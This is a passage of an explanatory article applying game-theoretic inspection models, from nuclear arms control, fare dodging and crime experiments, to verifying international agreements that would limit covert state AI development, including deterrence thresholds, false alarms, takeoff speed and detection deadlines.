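# Inspection games and the deterrence of covert AI development when the gain from cheating is uncertain

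## What is an inspection game, and why apply one to covert AI work?

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which one party has accepted a rule but might secretly break it, and an inspector checks on that party. The rule may come from an arms control treaty, a tax code or a city's tram fare rules. Inspectors rarely have the means to check everything, and the party under inspection knows this and can plan around it. This makes the problem one for game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies choices whose results depend on what others choose.

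Analysts built the first inspection games in the 1960s, for nuclear treaties. Proposed treaties to limit AI development raise the same difficulty, because a state could sign one and Continue developing AI in secret. Interest in such limits has grown. In July 2026, the think tank IFP reports, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Analysts can use an inspection game to work out how likely discovery must be before secret development is no longer worthwhile. The answer depends on how much the state would gain by cheating, which nobody can estimate firmly for AI.

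### Players, choices and outcomes

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, describes a simple version with two players. A state that has signed an agreement chooses whether to comply with it, and an inspector chooses whether to inspect. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the inspector is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). If the inspector never accuses an innocent state, these choices lead to one of three outcomes, and Avenhaus assigns each a payoff.

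| Outcome | Payoff to the state | Payoff to the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| The state complies | 0 | 0 |
| The state violates and the inspector detects it | −b | −a |
| The state violates and the inspector misses it | +d | −c |

The zeros stand for what each side gets when the state complies, and the other entries measure the difference from that. The gain, d, is how much better off a violator is than if it had complied, provided nobody detects the violation in time. The penalty, b, is how much worse off it is if somebody does. The penalty covers everything that makes a caught violator worse off than a state that complied, including fines, sanctions, wasted money and its rivals' response.

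Avenhaus assumes that an inspector loses more from missing a violation (c) than from catching one (a), and that both losses are above zero. Catching a violation still counts as a loss because the treaty was meant to prevent it.

The remaining quantity is the detection probability, p, which is the chance that the inspector finds a violation in time to act on it. Papers in this field usually work with the chance of missing it, β = 1 − p. A state that violates the agreement therefore loses b with probability p and wins d with probability β. Real inspectors can also accuse a state that has complied, and α is the chance of such a false alarm.

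In an inspection game, the inspector faces an opponent who may break a rule and try to hide it, unlike in ordinary quality control, such as testing light bulbs for faults. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) draw this distinction in *Inspection Games over Time*. They also exclude pure search problems, such as a submarine escaping a destroyer, because the submarine is breaking no rule. The presence of an opponent changes how one should judge a whole system of checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a rational violator of an AI treaty will pick the route on which it is least likely to be caught, so the system's chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance on its weakest route, and an average over all the routes would overstate it.

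### Detecting a violation and deterring one

In 1997 the treasurer of Munich complained that ticket inspectors on the city's public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus uses this case to show that revenue from fines is a poor guide to how well inspections work. A single inspector for the whole network would collect plenty of fines, because many passengers would ride free. If inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would pay the fare and there would be no fines to collect.

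Inspectors detect a violation when they find one that somebody has committed, and they deter one when the other party weighs p, b and d and decides not to start. The IAEA's statement of its purpose, which Avenhaus and Krieger quote, includes both timely detection of any diversion of nuclear material and deterrence "by the risk of early detection". Good deterrence leaves inspectors with little to find, so an observer cannot tell from a clean record alone whether the inspectors have deterred cheating or overlooked it.

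The two aims also require different information. Avenhaus and Krieger explain that an analyst planning inspections to catch a violation as early as possible needs only technical quantities, such as the number of inspections and the chance that each one detects a violation. To predict whether the inspections will deter, the analyst must also know what the other party would gain and lose. Avenhaus and Krieger concede that in many applications one can estimate these amounts only very roughly or not at all, and in much of their book they avoid the problem by assuming that the violation will happen and asking how soon inspectors can find it.

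That approach is unavailable when the question is deterrence. Avenhaus and Krieger recall a controversy at the IAEA over this issue. Choosing a detection probability can replace an explicit account of a state's gains and losses when there is only one state, but not when there are several with different incentives. Some administrators wanted to use it for several states anyway. The American statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they were looking for "a technical solution of a political problem".

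### Origins in arms control

In the early 1960s the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of arms control inspections, which Avenhaus counts as the first serious attempts. The urgent case was a ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs detect both underground explosions and earthquakes, so doubtful cases would require on-site inspections. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that much depended on the number of inspections. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev had offered three a year, and Washington was asking for seven.

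By then, Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, had put a problem of this kind into mathematical form. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) gave the inspector a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer series of events, such as seismic tremors. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, this was probably the first genuine inspection game in the open literature. Because the other side can count the inspections, it can cheat without risking inspection once they have all been used, but an inspector who saves them for later may miss an early violation.

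Others soon varied the rules. According to *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016), Harold Kuhn allowed for several intended violations, with the game continuing even after the inspector had caught one. Michael Maschler, in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (1966), changed who moves first by letting the inspector announce a randomised plan in advance. The other player has already promised to behave, so it cannot openly threaten to break the promise. This arrangement, called inspector leadership, helps the inspector. In von Stengel's own model, a state complies as long as inspections remain if the inspector has committed to a plan, but would cheat some of the time without that commitment.

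The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 began a second phase of research on inspection games. Inspectors now had to check accounts of nuclear material, and because every measurement of such material carries some error, the models had to include statistics. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, date this phase from 1968 to about 1985. They describe a third phase after it, dominated by the treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons, and by the perceived failures of nuclear safeguards in Iraq and North Korea. Rudolf Avenhaus, Morton Canty, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir did much of the work that turned scattered models into a field. *Inspection Games*, a handbook chapter by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), surveys applications well beyond arms control.

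Arms control administrators and political scientists have often complained that game theorists assume a state might cheat even though it has ratified the agreement. Avenhaus answers that the definition of a Nash equilibrium requires considering this possibility. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its choice while the other side's choice stays the same. To show that inspection and compliance form an equilibrium, one therefore has to work out what the state would get by cheating and find that it would be no better off.

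The answer is logically hard to fault, but it depends entirely on the figures for b and d. An analyst who sets d too low will have proved only that the state would resist a smaller temptation than the one it faces.

### What an AI agreement might forbid

No international agreement to halt or pause frontier AI development is in force, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted the full text of one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute is an American organisation that wants to prevent the early creation of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval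 and monitoring. The researchers estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. The draft would also prohibit groups of AI chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's top-end H100s outside monitored sites, as well as some research on better algorithms, since these can make up for a cap on computing.

A second proposal, Plan A, accepts more development. The AI Futures Project recommends it in the scenario *AI 2040*, in which superintelligence is delayed until 2040. The group thinks it would likely arrive in 2030 without government action. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as essentially an arms control deal between the United States and China. The economist Li Gan has built a game around the plan. According to the summary in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), each side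 would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters.

Both plans rely on verification mechanisms, which Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. Here the mechanisms must detect covert AI work, meaning AI development that an agreement forbids and a state carries out in secret. Gan calls the result a "secret advance". Covert AI work does not include a state's open withdrawal from the agreement or a rogue academic's violations without the state's knowledge.

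At the extreme, a state could hide a whole national programme. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, pictures a secret Manhattan Project for superintelligence, with data centres that inspectors do not suspect exist. Smaller projects would be harder to detect, because data centres and chips are the only ingredients of AI research that leave much of a physical trace, and some research needs few of them. Scher cites an estimate that developers found about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. A cluster of that size would fall under the 16-chip limit in the draft agreement, so a state could do forbidden research on permitted hardware. Its progress would be limited, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes computing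 power that is easier to notice.

### Takeoff and the size of the gain

A state's gain from covert AI work depends on how AI progresses, and in particular on what researchers call takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human experts to far surpassing them. The main reason to expect a distinct period of this kind is feedback. Once AI systems do AI research, better systems will develop their successors faster.

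In a slow takeoff, AI capability rises over years. A state that has worked in secret is ahead for a while, but its rivals soon reach the same point, so the lead is worth little. In a fast takeoff, capability rises over months or less, and a small lead may become overwhelming before anyone can close it. These scenarios are two points on a continuous range, and writers use the terms differently. Some reserve "slow" for a rise over decades. Others measure takeoff by economic growth. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports the AI researcher Paul Christiano's view that world output will double within four years before it first doubles within one.

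A decisive advantage is a lead large enough that rivals can no longer resist or punish the state that holds it. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on the book, one participant suggested that the American monopoly on the atom bomb in 1945 may have come close to such an advantage. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from far heavier losses than a few bombed cities. Christiano argued in the same discussion that if AI research grew slowly from a small part of the world's resources to most of what counts, it would not much matter who had specialised in it. A fast change, however, could take a company from 0.01% of the world's resources to 90%. He thought such an abrupt change fairly unlikely.

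The strategic worth of a hidden warhead is debatable, but both the state that hides it and the state that fears it know roughly what it would do. Inspection games can already handle gains that build up unevenly. In von Stengel's model, a thief of nuclear material gets the largest reward on completing the amount needed for a bomb, and the modeller knows that amount in advance. With covert AI work, by contrast, the same hidden data centre running the same training for the same year might yield a few months' lead in a slow takeoff or a decisive advantage in a fast one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues expect that AI doing its own research could produce substantially superhuman AI in "months or a few years", a range that covers both cases.

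The gain d therefore needs at least two values, a modest one for slow takeoff and a very large one for fast takeoff. A state deciding whether to cheat weights the fast scenario by q, the probability of fast takeoff. Deterrence requires a higher probability of detection as the gain grows relative to the penalty b. In the basic model, the threshold is d/(b + d).

Critics of AI treaties have raised a version of this worry, objecting that states would have too great an incentive to defect. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reports this objection and replies that a well-designed agreement can shrink the incentive by making it harder for a defector to build a large lead. The reply is strongest if takeoff is slow, because in a fast takeoff even a small lead might be enough to make defecting worthwhile.

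Takeoff speed also affects parts of the game other than d. The inspector may not know what value of q the state assumes, and so cannot tell how strong a temptation inspections must outweigh. A state that gains a decisive advantage might escape punishment altogether, in which case b also depends on takeoff. If capability rises within months, inspectors have less time to catch a violation before any response would come too late, which lowers p even if their numbers and equipment stay the same.

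## What probability of detection deters a violation?

In Avenhaus's arms control game, a state that cheats in secret loses b if caught and gains d if not, while a state that complies gets zero. A state that maximizes its expected payoff will therefore comply whenever the expected payoff from cheating is below zero.

### The deterrence threshold

To find the average result of cheating, one multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds the two:

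expected payoff from cheating = (1 − p)d − pb = d − p(b + d)

This amount falls in a straight line as p rises, from d if inspectors never detect a violation to −b if they always do. It passes zero at

p = d/(b + d)

which is the deterrence threshold. Above it, cheating costs the state more than it brings in. Avenhaus writes the same condition in terms of misses: the state complies if β is below 1/(1 + d/b). *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) treats the comparison as a definition, under which inspections have deterred a violation if they leave the state with less to expect from cheating than from complying.

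Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state would gain 9 from an undetected violation and lose 1 from a detected one. If inspectors catch 80% of violations, the expected value of cheating is 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1, so the state has an incentive to cheat even though it would probably be caught. At 95% detection, the expected value falls to −0.5, and the state does better to comply.

The probability of detection, p, needed to deter a violation depends only on the ratio of the gain from cheating, d, to the penalty if caught, b. A state that stands to gain 900 and lose 100 has the same threshold as one that stands to gain 9 and lose 1. The condition p > d/(b + d) is equivalent to p/(1 − p) > d/b, so the odds of detection must exceed the ratio of gain to penalty. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the odds must be better than nine to one.

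| Gain divided by penalty (d/b) | Detection probability above which cheating stops paying | Largest tolerable chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 99 | 99% | 1% |
| 999 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

In the lower rows, each roughly tenfold increase in the gain cuts the tolerable chance of a miss by a factor of about ten. That chance is b/(b + d), which is close to b/d when d is many times b. When d/b is 999, the state breaks even if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, because one success offsets 999 failures. The pattern does not hold for small gains, since raising d/b from 0.1 to 1 lowers the tolerable chance of a miss only from 91% to 50%.

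Percentages can make the lower rows look closer together than they are. Raising detection from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but it requires the inspector to find nine out of every ten violations that previously escaped.

For a given probability of detection p, the penalty b deters a violation only if it exceeds d(1 − p)/p, where d is the gain from cheating. The penalty must be more than nine times the gain if the chance of detection is 10%, but only more than a ninth of the gain if the chance is 90%. A larger penalty can therefore make up for weaker detection to some extent, and better detection for a smaller penalty. If the gain and the penalty both grow tenfold, the probability of detection needed for deterrence does not change.

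Fare dodging, another of Avenhaus's examples, shows how to measure d and b. A passenger who rides free and meets no inspector saves the fare, so d is the fare. One who meets an inspector saves the fare but pays the fine, so b is the fine minus the fare. The threshold d/(b + d) is therefore the fare divided by the fine. If a ticket cost 3 euros and the fine were 60, inspectors would have to check only one passenger in twenty. Avenhaus found that the real figures for Munich roughly fitted this rule.

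For a state, b and d must reflect how much its government cares about each outcome, including its attitude to risk. A government that dreads public disgrace has a larger b than one calculated from its financial losses alone. The calculation also treats d as a single known number and every timely detection as equally good, however long it took.

The probability of detection depends on how often inspections happen and how likely each one is to catch a violator. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) calls the second probability λ. To reach the threshold, the inspector must inspect with probability d/(b + d) divided by λ. If the gain is nine times the penalty and an inspection finds 95% of violations, the inspector has to inspect about 95% of the time. If an inspection finds only 85%, even certain inspection doesn't deter, because the violator still expects a profit.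 The paper excludes this case by assumption.

### False alarms

So far, a state that complies has risked no loss. Avenhaus then adds false alarms, which occur with probability α and each cause the state a loss f. He assumes that f is smaller than b.

A complying state under inspection now expects to lose fα, so the state complies if

−fα > −b(1 − β) + dβ

Moving the terms that contain β to one side gives the new limit on misses:

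β < (b − fα)/(b + d)

Without false alarms, α is zero and the limit returns to b/(b + d). With them the limit is lower, because a state that complies now risks being falsely accused, so detection must be more likely to deter a violation. The change is usually modest. In the example with a gain of 9 and a penalty of 1, suppose a false accusation means a loss of 0.5 for the state and happens in 10% of inspections. The tolerable chance of a miss then falls from 10% to 9.5%.

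False alarms cause much more trouble because reducing them means missing more violations. Inspectors who see a possible sign of a violation, such as unexplained electricity use, must decide how strong the evidence has to be before they accuse a state. If they never accuse anyone, the probability of a false alarm, α, is 0 and the probability of a miss, β, is 1, and if they accuse everyone, these values are reversed. Between these extremes, a lower standard of evidence catches more violators but also accuses more innocent states.

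An example with invented numbers illustrates how steeply false alarms can rise as the probability of detection increases. Suppose inspectors combine all their evidence into one score. The scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for complying states and on 3 for cheating states. The inspectors raise an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold they choose.

| Detection probability | False alarm probability, cheating states average 3 | False alarm probability, cheating states average 5 |
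|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 0.01% |
| 99% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 99.9% | 54% | 3% |

With the weaker evidence, inspectors who need to catch 99.9% of violators must accuse more than half of innocent states, and no treaty would survive that for long. The last column shows that better evidence helps far more than a greater readiness to accuse. If a state's gain from cheating is very large compared with the penalty, inspectors need tests that separate guilty from innocent states much more cleanly than if the gain were modest.

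Inspectors can reduce the problem by treating an alarm as a reason to look again. In a related model of repeated inspections, Avenhaus assumes that a follow-up always settles whether an alarm was false, that both sides lose a fixed amount from it, and that the game then continues. The loss f is then the disruption of an extra investigation, which is much smaller than the harm of an unjust punishment. A series of inspections needs no new theory as long as the players do not care when detection happens. According to *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992), it is then enough to consider the probabilities of a false alarm and of a miss over the whole series.

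### Why the inspector gains by announcing a plan

A high enough probability of detection makes compliance the state's best choice, provided that the inspector actually inspects. That condition fails if both sides choose simultaneously and inspecting has any cost for the inspector.

If the state is certain to comply, the only alarm an inspection can raise is a false one, which also harms the inspector, by an amount e. The inspector therefore prefers not to inspect. But a state that expects no inspection prefers to cheat, an inspector who expects cheating prefers to inspect, and a state that expects inspection prefers to comply. So no pair of definite choices is stable.

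What remains is a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random and each picks probabilities that leave the other indifferent. The state's probability of cheating must balance the inspector's costs and benefits. Inspecting a state that complies costs the inspector eα on average. If the state cheats, an inspection has a chance of 1 − β of turning a missed violation, which costs the inspector c, into a detected one, which costs only a. The two sides of the balance are equal when

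probability of cheating = eα / (eα + (c − a)(1 − β))

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that α and β are both 5%, that a false alarm lowers the inspector's payoff by 1, and that the inspector's payoff is 10 higher from catching a violation than from missing it. The state then cheats with a probability of about 0.5%. If a false alarm lowers the inspector's payoff by 10 instead, that probability rises to 5%. The formula gives zero when there are no false alarms and inspecting does not lower the inspector's payoff, which is why full compliance was stable in the basic game.

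Avenhaus restores compliance by having the inspector move first. The inspector now always inspects, chooses only the false alarm probability, and credibly announces it before the state acts. At some probability α₀, the state is indifferent between complying and cheating. If the inspector announces a lower probability, inspections miss too many violations and the state cheats. If the inspector announces a higher one, the state complies, but the inspector raises more false alarms than necessary. The inspector therefore does best by announcing α₀, and the state complies.

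This threshold relies on a state complying when it is exactly indifferent between complying and cheating. Maschler postulated that such a state would choose the action that suits the inspector. Von Stengel gives a better reason. If an indifferent state were going to cheat, the inspector could announce a slightly higher probability of inspection and make compliance strictly better, so cheating at the point of indifference cannot be part of a stable outcome. In practice, an inspector would want some margin above the threshold anyway, since nobody can measure b and d exactly.

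When inspections are scarce, the inspector announces how likely each one is but keeps the timing secret. Maschler imagined using a roulette wheel in each period to determine whether to inspect. The state must be able to verify the wheel's odds but must not see the result before choosing its action.

A small case of von Stengel's game shows how much the announcement helps the inspector. There are two periods, the inspector has one inspection, and the state wants to commit one violation. An inspection in the same period always catches the violation. The penalty equals the gain, and the inspector loses half as much from a caught violation as from a missed one. If both sides choose simultaneously in each period, the inspector inspects in the first period with probability one third, and the state cheats in that period with probability two thirds. If the inspector announces the same inspection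 probability in advance and is bound by it, the state complies in the first period. The inspector's expected loss falls from two thirds of the loss from a missed violation to one third, while the state's expected payoff is the same in both versions.

The announcement does not make up for the missing second inspection. If the wheel lands on an inspection in the first period, the state knows that none is left and cheats safely in the next. An agreement that needs lasting compliance must therefore never run out of inspections. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could fix the overall frequency of inspections and use a public random device to choose when they occur.

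An inspector who has obtained compliance by announcing an inspection plan will be tempted to abandon it quietly, because inspecting a state known to comply looks like a waste of money. The announcement works only if the inspector cannot abandon the plan, or if the state believes it cannot. A fixed budget and a schedule written into a treaty would help.

### Do heavier penalties reduce violations?

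When the detection probability is fixed, the threshold implies that a heavier penalty means fewer violations. The economist Gary Becker built an influential theory of crime on this reasoning in 1968. The political scientist George Tsebelis used the simultaneous inspection game to challenge it in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990). He treated crime as a game between criminals and the police and concluded that harsher penalties change how the police behave but not the crime rate.

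*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) sets out a simple version of the argument. An inspection costs the inspector a fixed amount, and an inspector who catches a criminal earns a fixed reward. In the mixed equilibrium, people commit crimes with a probability equal to the cost of inspection divided by the reward. Inspectors inspect with a probability equal to the gain from crime divided by the punishment. The punishment therefore affects only the probability of inspection.

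If the government raises the punishment, crime at first becomes less attractive. Inspectors then find too few criminals to cover their costs, so they inspect less until crime is worth the risk again. The crime rate settles at the level where inspectors just break even, which is the same as before because their costs and rewards have not changed.

Avenhaus's game has the same property, because the formula for the probability of cheating contains the inspector's payoffs and the two error rates but neither b nor d. Suppose the gain is 9, the state loses 0.5 from a false alarm, and the other numbers are the same as in the first example of a mixed equilibrium. To keep the state indifferent between cheating and complying, the inspector must inspect 95% of the time if the penalty is 1, but only half the time if it is 10. The state cheats with a probability of about 0.5% in both cases.

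By the same logic, a larger gain should lead to more inspection and no more cheating. But Tsebelis's result applies only while the inspector can inspect more often, which limits how reassuring it is about covert AI work. In the example, an inspector who misses 5% of violations has to inspect every time once the gain is 18.5 times the penalty. If the gain is any larger, no frequency of inspection will deter the state, and its probability of cheating jumps from 0.5% to 100%.

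### Replies to the penalty puzzle

Weissing and Ostrom (1991) replied to Tsebelis in *Crime and Punishment*. They accepted that analysts should treat law enforcement as a game but found that his result holds only in some games. Much depends on whether the penalty also affects the inspector. In Avenhaus's model of the Munich trams, the transport company keeps the fines, and the share of passengers who ride without paying equals the cost of checking a passenger divided by the fine. Doubling the fine doubles the value of each catch to the company and halves the share of passengers who dodge the fare. In the game of Kolokoltsov and colleagues, the inspector also collects the fine, and violations again become rarer as the fine rises.

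Arms control inspectors collect no fines, and punishing a violator may do considerable harm to the states that back them. Sanctions interrupt trade for both sides, and military action is worse. In Avenhaus's formula, this harm raises a, the inspector's loss from a detected violation, and brings it closer to c, the loss from a missed one. If this reduces the benefit of catching a violation from 10 to 1 in the numerical example, the state's probability of cheating rises from about 0.5% to 5%. In the simultaneous game, a heavier penalty can therefore increase violations if it also harms the states that impose it.

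Tsebelis (1993) defended his result in *Penalty and Crime* by deriving it from two more elaborate models, one in which the police and the public are uncertain about each other and one in which they have more than two options. Others questioned whether a single encounter is the right model. Rauhut and Junker mention an objection by Bianco and colleagues that the inspected party might strike a deal with the inspector and promise not to commit the crime.

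*Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) models an inspector who plans for the long run and faces a population of short-sighted, imperfectly rational would-be criminals. In the model, this inspector does exactly as well as one who can commit to a probability of inspection. Tsebelis's police cut back as soon as crime becomes rare, but a forward-looking inspector also considers the crimes that would follow from cutting back, and so has a reason to keep inspecting without any formal commitment.

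Andreozzi's result supports the idea that a permanent inspectorate can deter violations through its reputation. The result applies only partly to an agreement among a few powerful states, because they can look as far ahead as the inspector can, and each could wait and cheat on the one occasion that matters most.

If the inspector does commit to a plan, most of the puzzle disappears. The state complies at the announced level of inspection. A heavier penalty then saves money on inspections, because the inspector can announce a lower level and the state will still comply.

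### Laboratory experiments

The sociologist Heiko Rauhut tested the puzzle with 196 students in Leipzig and reported the results in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009). Rauhut and Junker then used the same data to study why the students behaved as they did. The students first earned money in a knowledge quiz. Half then became "inspectees", who could steal from one another, and half became inspectors. In each of 30 rounds, the computer formed new groups of two inspectees and two inspectors.

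A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector could spend 5 points to check one inspectee, and earned 10 points for catching a theft. The punishment was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. A caught thief kept the 5 stolen points, so the net penalty b was 1 in the mild condition and 20 in the severe one. With a gain d of 5, the threshold d/(b + d) is 83% in the mild condition and 20% in the severe one, and these are also the equilibrium inspection rates. The equilibrium theft rate is 50% in both conditions.

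| Punishment | Theft, in equilibrium | Theft, observed | Inspection, in equilibrium | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points, in the first 15 rounds | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| 6 points, in the last 15 rounds | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
| 25 points, in the first 15 rounds | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| 25 points, in the last 15 rounds | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |

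The observed ranges cover the middle half of the averages for individual rounds. Inspectors inspected less when punishment was severe, as Tsebelis's argument implies, but the drop was much smaller than the argument implies. Theft also fell, although under the same argument it should not have. An early analysis of the data, *Crime and Punishment* (Rauhut 2006), estimated that severe punishment reduced theft by 21 percentage points and inspection by 15.

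The figures also show that theft became less common once inspection passed the threshold, but did not stop. Under severe punishment, the inspection rates in the table were well above the 20% threshold, so a theft lost the thief between about 3 and 9 points on average, but students still stole in a third to a half of the cases. Under mild punishment, inspection was too rare to deter theft, which gained the thief between 1 and 2 points on average, yet many students did not steal.

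Rauhut and Junker attribute the pattern to the limits of human reasoning. They simulated the experiment with artificial players who learned from experience, and added varying amounts of randomness. Players without randomness produced average rates close to the equilibrium. Adding randomness to the players' estimates of what others would do could not reproduce the students' behaviour, but the simulation fitted well when about half the weight in each decision was random. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are not fully rational. A perfectly strategic inspector would respond to a heavier punishment by inspecting less, which would cancel its effect, but real inspectors do not reduce their inspections enough to do so.

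A government has analysts and time, so it would probably make fewer random decisions than students playing for a few euros. On the other hand, the students could learn over 30 rounds what happened to thieves, although Rauhut found that they learned only slowly. A government considering covert AI work may face the choice only once. The inspectors in Leipzig also could not commit to an inspection rate. The experiment therefore tested the simultaneous game, and it provides little evidence about how people respond to an inspector who announces a plan and keeps to it.

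In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) later tested the other half of the argument, that inspectors' incentives should affect only the behavior of the people they inspect. Rauhut had 200 participants play a similar game and varied the incentives to inspect. Stronger incentives reduced theft, as the equilibrium implies, but also increased inspection, which in equilibrium they should not. People responded to their own incentives as well as to their opponents'. An inspectorate could therefore benefit from paying inspectors for what they find, which appears both to increase inspection and to reduce violations.

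An agreement can also reward compliance instead of punishing violations. In *Encouraging compliance*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) compared fines with bonuses in an experimental inspection game. In theory, fines reduce violations, but bonuses increase them if the authority pays one whenever an inspection confirms compliance. Each inspection then costs more, so the authority inspects less and cheating becomes safer. In the experiment, fines deterred violations as predicted, but bonuses affected compliance much less than predicted, so the danger that rewards will backfire seems smaller in practice than in theory.

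## How does the time taken to detect a violation enter the models?

The threshold d/(b + d) applies to the probability that inspectors find a violation in time. A violation they find too late counts as undetected, because by then the violator has what it wanted. In nuclear safeguards, the deadline is the time a state needs to turn diverted nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb, which the IAEA calls the conversion time. Avenhaus and Krieger treat the inspector as winning the game only if it detects the diversion within that time, and as losing if it detects it later.

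They trace two families of models to the IAEA's statement of its purpose. Some models are based on the phrase "timely detection", which suggests a deadline, and consider only whether the inspector meets it. Others are based on "the risk of early detection", which suggests that sooner is always better, so the violator's gain grows until the violation is detected.

### A few inspections over many periods

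In Dresher's game, the state can count the inspections and may commit one violation. The deadline for detection is the strictest kind, because the inspector catches the violation only by inspecting in the period when it happens. The gain from cheating and the penalty for being caught both equal 1.

One solves such a game by recursion, starting from the end. If no inspections are left, the state cheats safely and gains 1. If there are as many inspections left as periods, it complies and gets 0. With two periods and one inspection, the inspector inspects in the first period with probability one third, as in the small case described earlier, and the state expects to gain one third.

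These results are enough to solve the game with three periods and one inspection. Let x be the probability of an inspection in the first period. If the state cheats at once, it loses 1 with probability x and gains 1 otherwise. If it waits, an inspection in the first period leaves it free to cheat later for a gain of 1, while no inspection leads to the two-period game, worth one third. The inspector chooses x to make the two options equal:

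1 − 2x = x + (1 − x)/3

The solution is x = 1/4, and the state's expected gain is 1/2. Each further period can be added in the same way.

The state's expected gain in this game stays above zero whenever there are fewer inspections than periods, however large the penalty, because the state can wait to cheat until the inspections run out, which sometimes brings a gain and never a loss.

Von Stengel extended the game to several violations with different rewards and found that the inspector's best plan depends only on how many periods and inspections are left. Suppose the state can violate twice in the three-period game, with a reward of 1 each time. The inspector still inspects in the first period with probability one quarter, and the state expects to gain 0.75. If the second violation is worth 10 instead, the plan stays the same, but the expected gain rises to 3.

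This helps an inspector who cannot know how many violations have already succeeded. However, von Stengel proved that it holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to the reward at stake. The last step of a covert AI programme might be worth far more than the earlier ones but bring the same sanctions. An inspector would then need to know how far the programme had got.

The best plan also depends on what counts as a violation. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, consider a polluter with a truckload of toxic waste to dispose of each period. Dumping a load in the river costs nothing unless the inspector is watching, in which case the polluter loses 1 and the game continues. Legal disposal costs 1/2. With twenty periods and a single inspection, the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 1/2. In Dresher's game with the same number of periods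 and inspections, that probability is 1/21, because a state with one violation to commit can choose when to commit it.

Covert AI work does not closely resemble either case because a secret data centre is a single violation that goes on for months, so an inspector who misses it in March may still find it in April.

### A deadline for detection

*Timely inspection and deterrence*, the 2001 paper by Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, sets an explicit deadline for detection, called the critical time. This is the longest that inspectors can take to detect a violation if the agreement is to meet its objectives. In the basic version, a reference period such as a year consists of L intervals of this length. The inspector carries out k inspections, each at the end of an interval, and the state may start one violation at the beginning of any interval. An inspection can catch the violation in time only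 if it takes place at the end of that same interval. Both sides fix their plans in advance, so the state cannot time its violation by counting the inspections already made.

Without false alarms, the inspector does best to make every interval equally likely to end in an inspection. The chance of an inspection at the right moment is then k/L. If such an inspection finds the violation with probability λ, the probability of timely detection is λk/L, and the state complies if

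λk/L > d/(b + d)

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold from the basic model. Time enters through L, because halving the critical time doubles the number of intervals in a year and therefore the number of inspections needed for the same probability of detection.

Avenhaus and Krieger apply the condition to a museum guarded by night watchmen. A shift lasts twelve hours and a theft takes a quarter of an hour, so L is 48. If a round always catches a thief at work and the penalty is three times the gain, the threshold is 25%. The watchmen reach it with twelve rounds a night, or one an hour on average.

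False alarms affect how many inspections are needed for deterrence, because more inspections also mean more false accusations. In one of Avenhaus and Krieger's numerical examples, the gain and the penalty are both 19, an inspection catches about 94% of violations, and each inspection of an innocent state has a 25% chance of a false alarm that costs the state 1. With 50 intervals, 33 inspections are enough to deter a violation by their formula, compared with 27 if there were no false alarms.

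With 120 intervals, no number of inspections is enough. Deterrence would take about 100 inspections, but a complying state would then expect to lose about 25 from false alarms, more than the penalty for a real violation. A state that cheats at the start avoids these losses because, in this model, the game ends one interval after a violation. Deterrence under a short deadline therefore requires both more inspections and a low rate of false alarms.

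### A gain that grows until detection

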